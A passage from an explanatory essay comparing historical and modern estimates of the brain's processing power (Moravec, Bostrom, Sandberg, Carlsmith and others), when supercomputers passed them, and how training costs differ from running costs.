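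Each hardware estimate therefore has its own software problem. A forecaster who takes Moravec's 10^14 and then assumes that neuroscientists will supply the program by copying a brain neuron by neuron has combined the low hardware requirement of one plan with the easy software of another.

Bostrom was more worried about timing. He thought that by the time researchers could assemble artificial neurons into a working brain, they would also know how to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needed less computation. But they might have to build a whole brain before they could build these replacements. The first human-level machine would then have to simulate every neuron, and the thousandfold reduction in computation would come too late to affect the date he was trying to forecast. He kept 10^17 as his upper estimate and guessed that researchers would achieve at least some of the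 reduction beforehand.

Moravec could describe a substitute for the retina that needs little computation, without needing a whole brain, because physiologists already knew roughly what the optic nerve carries. This is much harder elsewhere in the brain. According to Carlsmith, neuroscientists don't know what most circuits do, except those close to the senses and muscles, so they can't tell which simplified models would be good enough. Bostrom's worry is therefore serious for most of the cortex.

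Robin Hanson later proposed an approach between imitating the brain's parts and matching its performance, quoted in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (Lee, 2011). He argued that copying a biological signal processor requires identifying only its key signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs, a tiny fraction of its physical detail. His evidence was that 200,000 people had artificial ears, none of which simulates the physics of a real ear. But an artificial ear sends its signals to an intact brain and was built by designers who knew what signals it should send, neither of which is true of a replacement for the whole cortex.

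Making the wiring diagram that Moravec took for granted would also be an enormous project. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, for which experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting mistakes in the automated tracing. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. Better AI tracing is quickly reducing the time needed, but copying every neuron isn't yet an easy way to avoid the software problem.

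### Objections to Moravec's 1998 paper

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published readers' comments on it. In one, Paul Hughes asked why Moravec treated a neuron as an on/off switch. Neurons contain a scaffold of protein tubes called microtubules, and Hughes thought that if these take part in computation, the estimate should rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared a program with the output of the whole retina rather than starting from neurons. He said the comparison therefore already included every mechanism inside the retina, unless the retina produces results that nobody suspects.

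This is the main advantage of matching performance, and it is a good answer for the retina. But it doesn't defend the estimate for the whole brain, because the cortex may use mechanisms that the retina lacks. The physicist Wlodzislaw Duch gave a shorter answer, that he saw no evidence of microtubules computing anything.

Sandberg called the estimates of brain capacity "fairly robust", but preferred to scale by neuron count, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too small. He seems to have got the direction wrong, because his own ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, applied to a retina of 1,000 MIPS, gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large.

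Sandberg also made an estimate of his own, using groups of neurons. He divided the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons, which he rounded to 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are

10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 links between columns.

At 100 impulses per second on each link and one instruction per impulse, this comes to 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS.

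Grouping the neurons into columns didn't reduce the computation in Sandberg's estimate, because his columns had about 10^14 links, roughly as many as the synapses in other forecasts. A column of 100 neurons with 5,000 synapses each has 500,000 synapses, half as many as the million links Sandberg gave it. In 2012 Kurzweil used groups of about the same size, which he called pattern recognisers. Carlsmith reports that Kurzweil allowed each one 3,000 calculations per cycle and 100 cycles per second, and got about 10^14 calculations per second for the brain. Each of Sandberg's columns needs 10^8 instructions per second, while each of Kurzweil's pattern recognisers needs 3 × 10^5 calculations per second. These figures differ by a factor of about 300 at almost the same level of detail, so the processing power needed also depends on how much of each group's signalling the program has to reproduce.

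Moravec rejected counts of this kind, writing in his reply that it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The brain has to work with shallow layers of very slow components, but he thought a robot with fast serial processors could use better methods.

Hanson doubted that hardware determined how fast AI progressed. Moravec had argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster computers, citing chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because processing speed seemed to limit progress in them. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer wouldn't supply.

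Moravec answered that intuition requires both about 10^12 operations per second and about 10^12 bytes of accumulated knowledge. He admitted that if a few researchers suddenly got "100 Teraops" (10^14 operations per second, his own figure for the brain), other bottlenecks would appear. So he didn't believe that a machine of that speed would be enough to produce human-level AI quickly.

Hanson also asked whether it would make sense to fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer costing $100,000 a year, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The computers would have to improve a millionfold, which would take 20 years. Ten researchers with the entire computer budget would each have 100 times as much computing and would reach 100 million MIPS in year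 14, or year 13 if they also got the salaries of the other 990. But Moravec thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time.

Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials are needed and how their rate depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. An estimate of the brain's speed sets the hardware target in such a model but doesn't help determine the number of trials.

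Duch made a similar complaint, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, whereas AI researchers' computers had been a hundred million times too slow. Such slow computers would explain why earlier programs failed, but that doesn't show that programs on faster computers would succeed.

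### Merkle and Donaldson on what the number means

Thomas Donaldson had raised the same issue in 1989, when he asked what Merkle's estimate was supposed to mean. A computer needs software and a suitable architecture as well as processing power. A machine that runs one benchmark quickly may run another slowly, so a single speed for the brain might not mean much.

Merkle agreed with nearly all of this but thought it didn't matter. He argued that the brain is proof that a device of a certain capacity, properly arranged, can do everything people do. A device designed for the same task with a million times the capacity could therefore do it a million times as fast, or do a million such tasks at once. He expected such speeds because neurons have delays of about a millisecond and future computers would have delays of less than a nanosecond.

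Merkle's argument works only if the new device is arranged at least as well as the brain. He acknowledged this in a bracketed remark, saying he assumed he could "peek at your design and steal the good ideas". He expected to image a brain in molecular detail, work out what each small region does, build equivalents and connect them in the same pattern, even if nobody understood the pattern. His number therefore applies as he intended only to a machine that copies the brain part by part.

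Slow communication between processors can limit other arrangements, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s and early 1990s. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. The workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS.

### The cost at each level of detail

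Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, addressed the disagreement by giving a separate estimate for each level of detail. The table shows five. AI Impacts and Carlsmith quote figures from the study.

| What the computer imitates | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, by their average activity | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their impulses (a "spiking neural network") | 10^18 |
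| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemical concentrations as well (the "metabolome") | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Even the level that needs the least computing needs ten times Moravec's estimate. Simulating individual neurons takes 10^18 FLOPs per second, ten times Bostrom's 10^17, because the study assumed shorter time steps. Carlsmith suspects that the figure should be higher, since 10^15 synapses, each needing 10 FLOPs per step at 1,000 steps per second, would take 10^19.

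Estimates for the finest levels are even less certain. Carlsmith cites a 2018 estimate by Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, that a real-time molecular simulation would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. The last row of the table, which also describes molecules, is more than 10^13 times higher.

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual impulses and the metabolome, which corresponds to a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. They were also answering a question about emulating a brain, which Moravec never proposed to do.

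The Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched the Blue Brain project in 2005, planning to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a computer running at 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. In a postscript to his paper, Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for the whole brain. But at the project's 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, the 10^11 neurons he had assumed in 1998 would require about 2 × 10^20, so he must have used about 10^10 neurons this time. He treated the result as a possible upper limit, since a successful simulation would show that this much computing is enough without ruling out a program that needs less.

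### Carlsmith's report

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith compares the same problem to asking how many bricks it would take to build a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the same job as the steel, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge makes no sense until you say what you want to know.

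He lists four things that "equivalent to the brain" could mean. The first is the speed required to do the brain's tasks by any means, which is the closest to what Moravec wanted. The second is the speed required to do them in a way that resembles the brain, as in Bostrom's simulation of every neuron, though someone then has to decide how close the resemblance must be. The third is the speed required by a program that engineers could realistically find or train. The fourth covers looser analogies between brains and computers. Someone forecasting AI needs the third, which none of the 1990s calculations estimated directly.

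Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. His examples include reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week and getting a perfect score on a set of new competition mathematics problems within six hours. Only task performance counts, so the system doesn't have to be conscious or resemble a particular person.

He used four methods. Three are more careful versions of the forecasters' methods: estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a region whose function a program can match, and calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy use. The fourth estimates computation from communication. AI Impacts found that eight top supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every message per second they could pass through a network. If the brain has the same ratio, its 1.8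 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second correspond to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Paul Christiano compared the brain with a single V100, a graphics chip used for AI that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. By his rough figures, the chip moves ten times as much data over short distances as the brain does and 300 times as much over long ones, so the brain may compute no more than the chip. Comparing memory gives a much higher estimate, because storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The method adds little because its estimates depend so heavily on which resource is compared, and Carlsmith gives it little weight.

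He relied mostly on estimates of the computing power needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal judgements, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

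Much of the disagreement among those experts came from where they put the burden of proof. Markus Meister, the retina researcher, starts with a simple model and asks for evidence that it leaves out something important. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, would rather plan for the worst case until someone shows that a simplification works. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

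Studying the brain's parts might not lead to Moravec's efficient programs, even with perfect data. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything they liked. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processed information.

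The same comparison with chips suggests that counting parts can greatly overstate how much computing a machine does. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1.5 × 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 3 × 10^19 operations per second, 300,000 times the chip's actual speed. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith finds it plausible that less than 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough for a program that doesn't model each neuron separately.

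At modern estimates of firing rates, Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second may be enough to simulate individual neurons as well as groups of them. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, handles 100 to 10,000 synaptic events per second. Moravec's figure allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is in the middle of that range. He thought this was too few because of how fast a neuron can fire, but few neurons fire that fast for long. His figure may cover every neuron if each event takes only one addition and the program can skip quiet neurons. If each event takes 100 operations, he was right that it covers only groups.

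### When computers reached these speeds

The fastest computers have passed all the main estimates from the 1990s. The table lists the first machine to exceed each speed on the standard arithmetic test for ranking supercomputers, which measures speed in FLOP/s.

| Operations per second | Estimate | First machine to exceed it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
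| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 2005 |
| 10^16 | Merkle's synapse count | K computer, Japan | 2011 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, 1998 | Summit, United States | 2018 |

By October 2005, when Bostrom announced in a postscript that computers had passed Moravec's estimate, Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. Summit began at about 1.2 × 10^17, roughly 80,000 times the speed of the best machine at the end of 1997. That is a little over 16 doublings in 20 and a half years, or one every 15 months, halfway between the two rates Bostrom had assumed. Computers reached both of his estimates within the dates he gave, even though they reached the second six years after the period for which he trusted Moore's law.

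Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study was slightly less accurate about the next step. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, it gave 2019 as the earliest year for a supercomputer that could run a spiking neural network, at 10^18 FLOP/s. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass that speed on the standard test.

Cheap computers took longer. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec as writing in 2009 that home computers had reached only about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. That required a 10,000-fold increase, or a little over 13 doublings, so he was now assuming that their power would double every 18 to 27 months instead of every 12. He blamed a slowdown in cost reductions since 1990, but Grace knew of no evidence for one and found recent prices in line with Moravec's earlier forecast.

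In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, according to Carlsmith, so the cost of Moravec's 10^14 operations per second was within a factor of ten of the price he had set. But the V100 has only 3 × 10^10 bytes of onboard memory, less than a three-thousandth of the 10^14 bytes Moravec had expected to come with that speed.

None of these machines tested the estimates of the brain's processing power. Bostrom noted in 2005 that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, but this doesn't count against Moravec's figure. Moravec had claimed only that the right program would run at that speed, and nobody had the program. The supercomputers were also busy with other work. When a reader named David Villa suggested in 1998 that it would be worth $20 million just to prove that a machine could match a person, Moravec replied that the cost would be hundreds of millions and that he would rather wait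 for prices to fall.

A test could clearly show that an estimate of the minimum computing speed was too high, but not that it was too low. If a program did everything a person can do on a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s, that speed would be enough, and any higher estimate of the minimum would be wrong. If programs kept failing at that speed, the computer might be too slow, or the programs might be badly designed.

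### Running a program and training one

Even with the right design, producing a program by machine learning takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that recognises images. It uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one image, and training it took about 10^19, enough to classify a billion images. If people recognise ten images per second, a computer just fast enough to keep up with them would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to train the network. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, trained on about five million games, which would take a person playing ten a day over 1,300 years.

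The same arithmetic applies to a program that matches the brain. Suppose it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and must learn from about 30 years (10^9 seconds) of experience. Running it for that long takes 10^24 FLOPs, not counting the work of adjusting its connections or any failed attempts. A computer as fast as the brain would take 30 years. Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020 at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, could finish in a month. This is why Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates as one input to a forecast of training costs, instead of looking for the year when computers match the brain.

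Moravec had anticipated part of this in 1998. He pointed out that an animal has to learn everything for itself, while one robot's learning can be copied to all the others. He therefore expected manufacturers to train their robots on factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the machines inside the robots. If each robot needs 10^14 instructions per second, the factory supercomputer needs 10^17, which is the speed Bostrom thought necessary for simulating every neuron.
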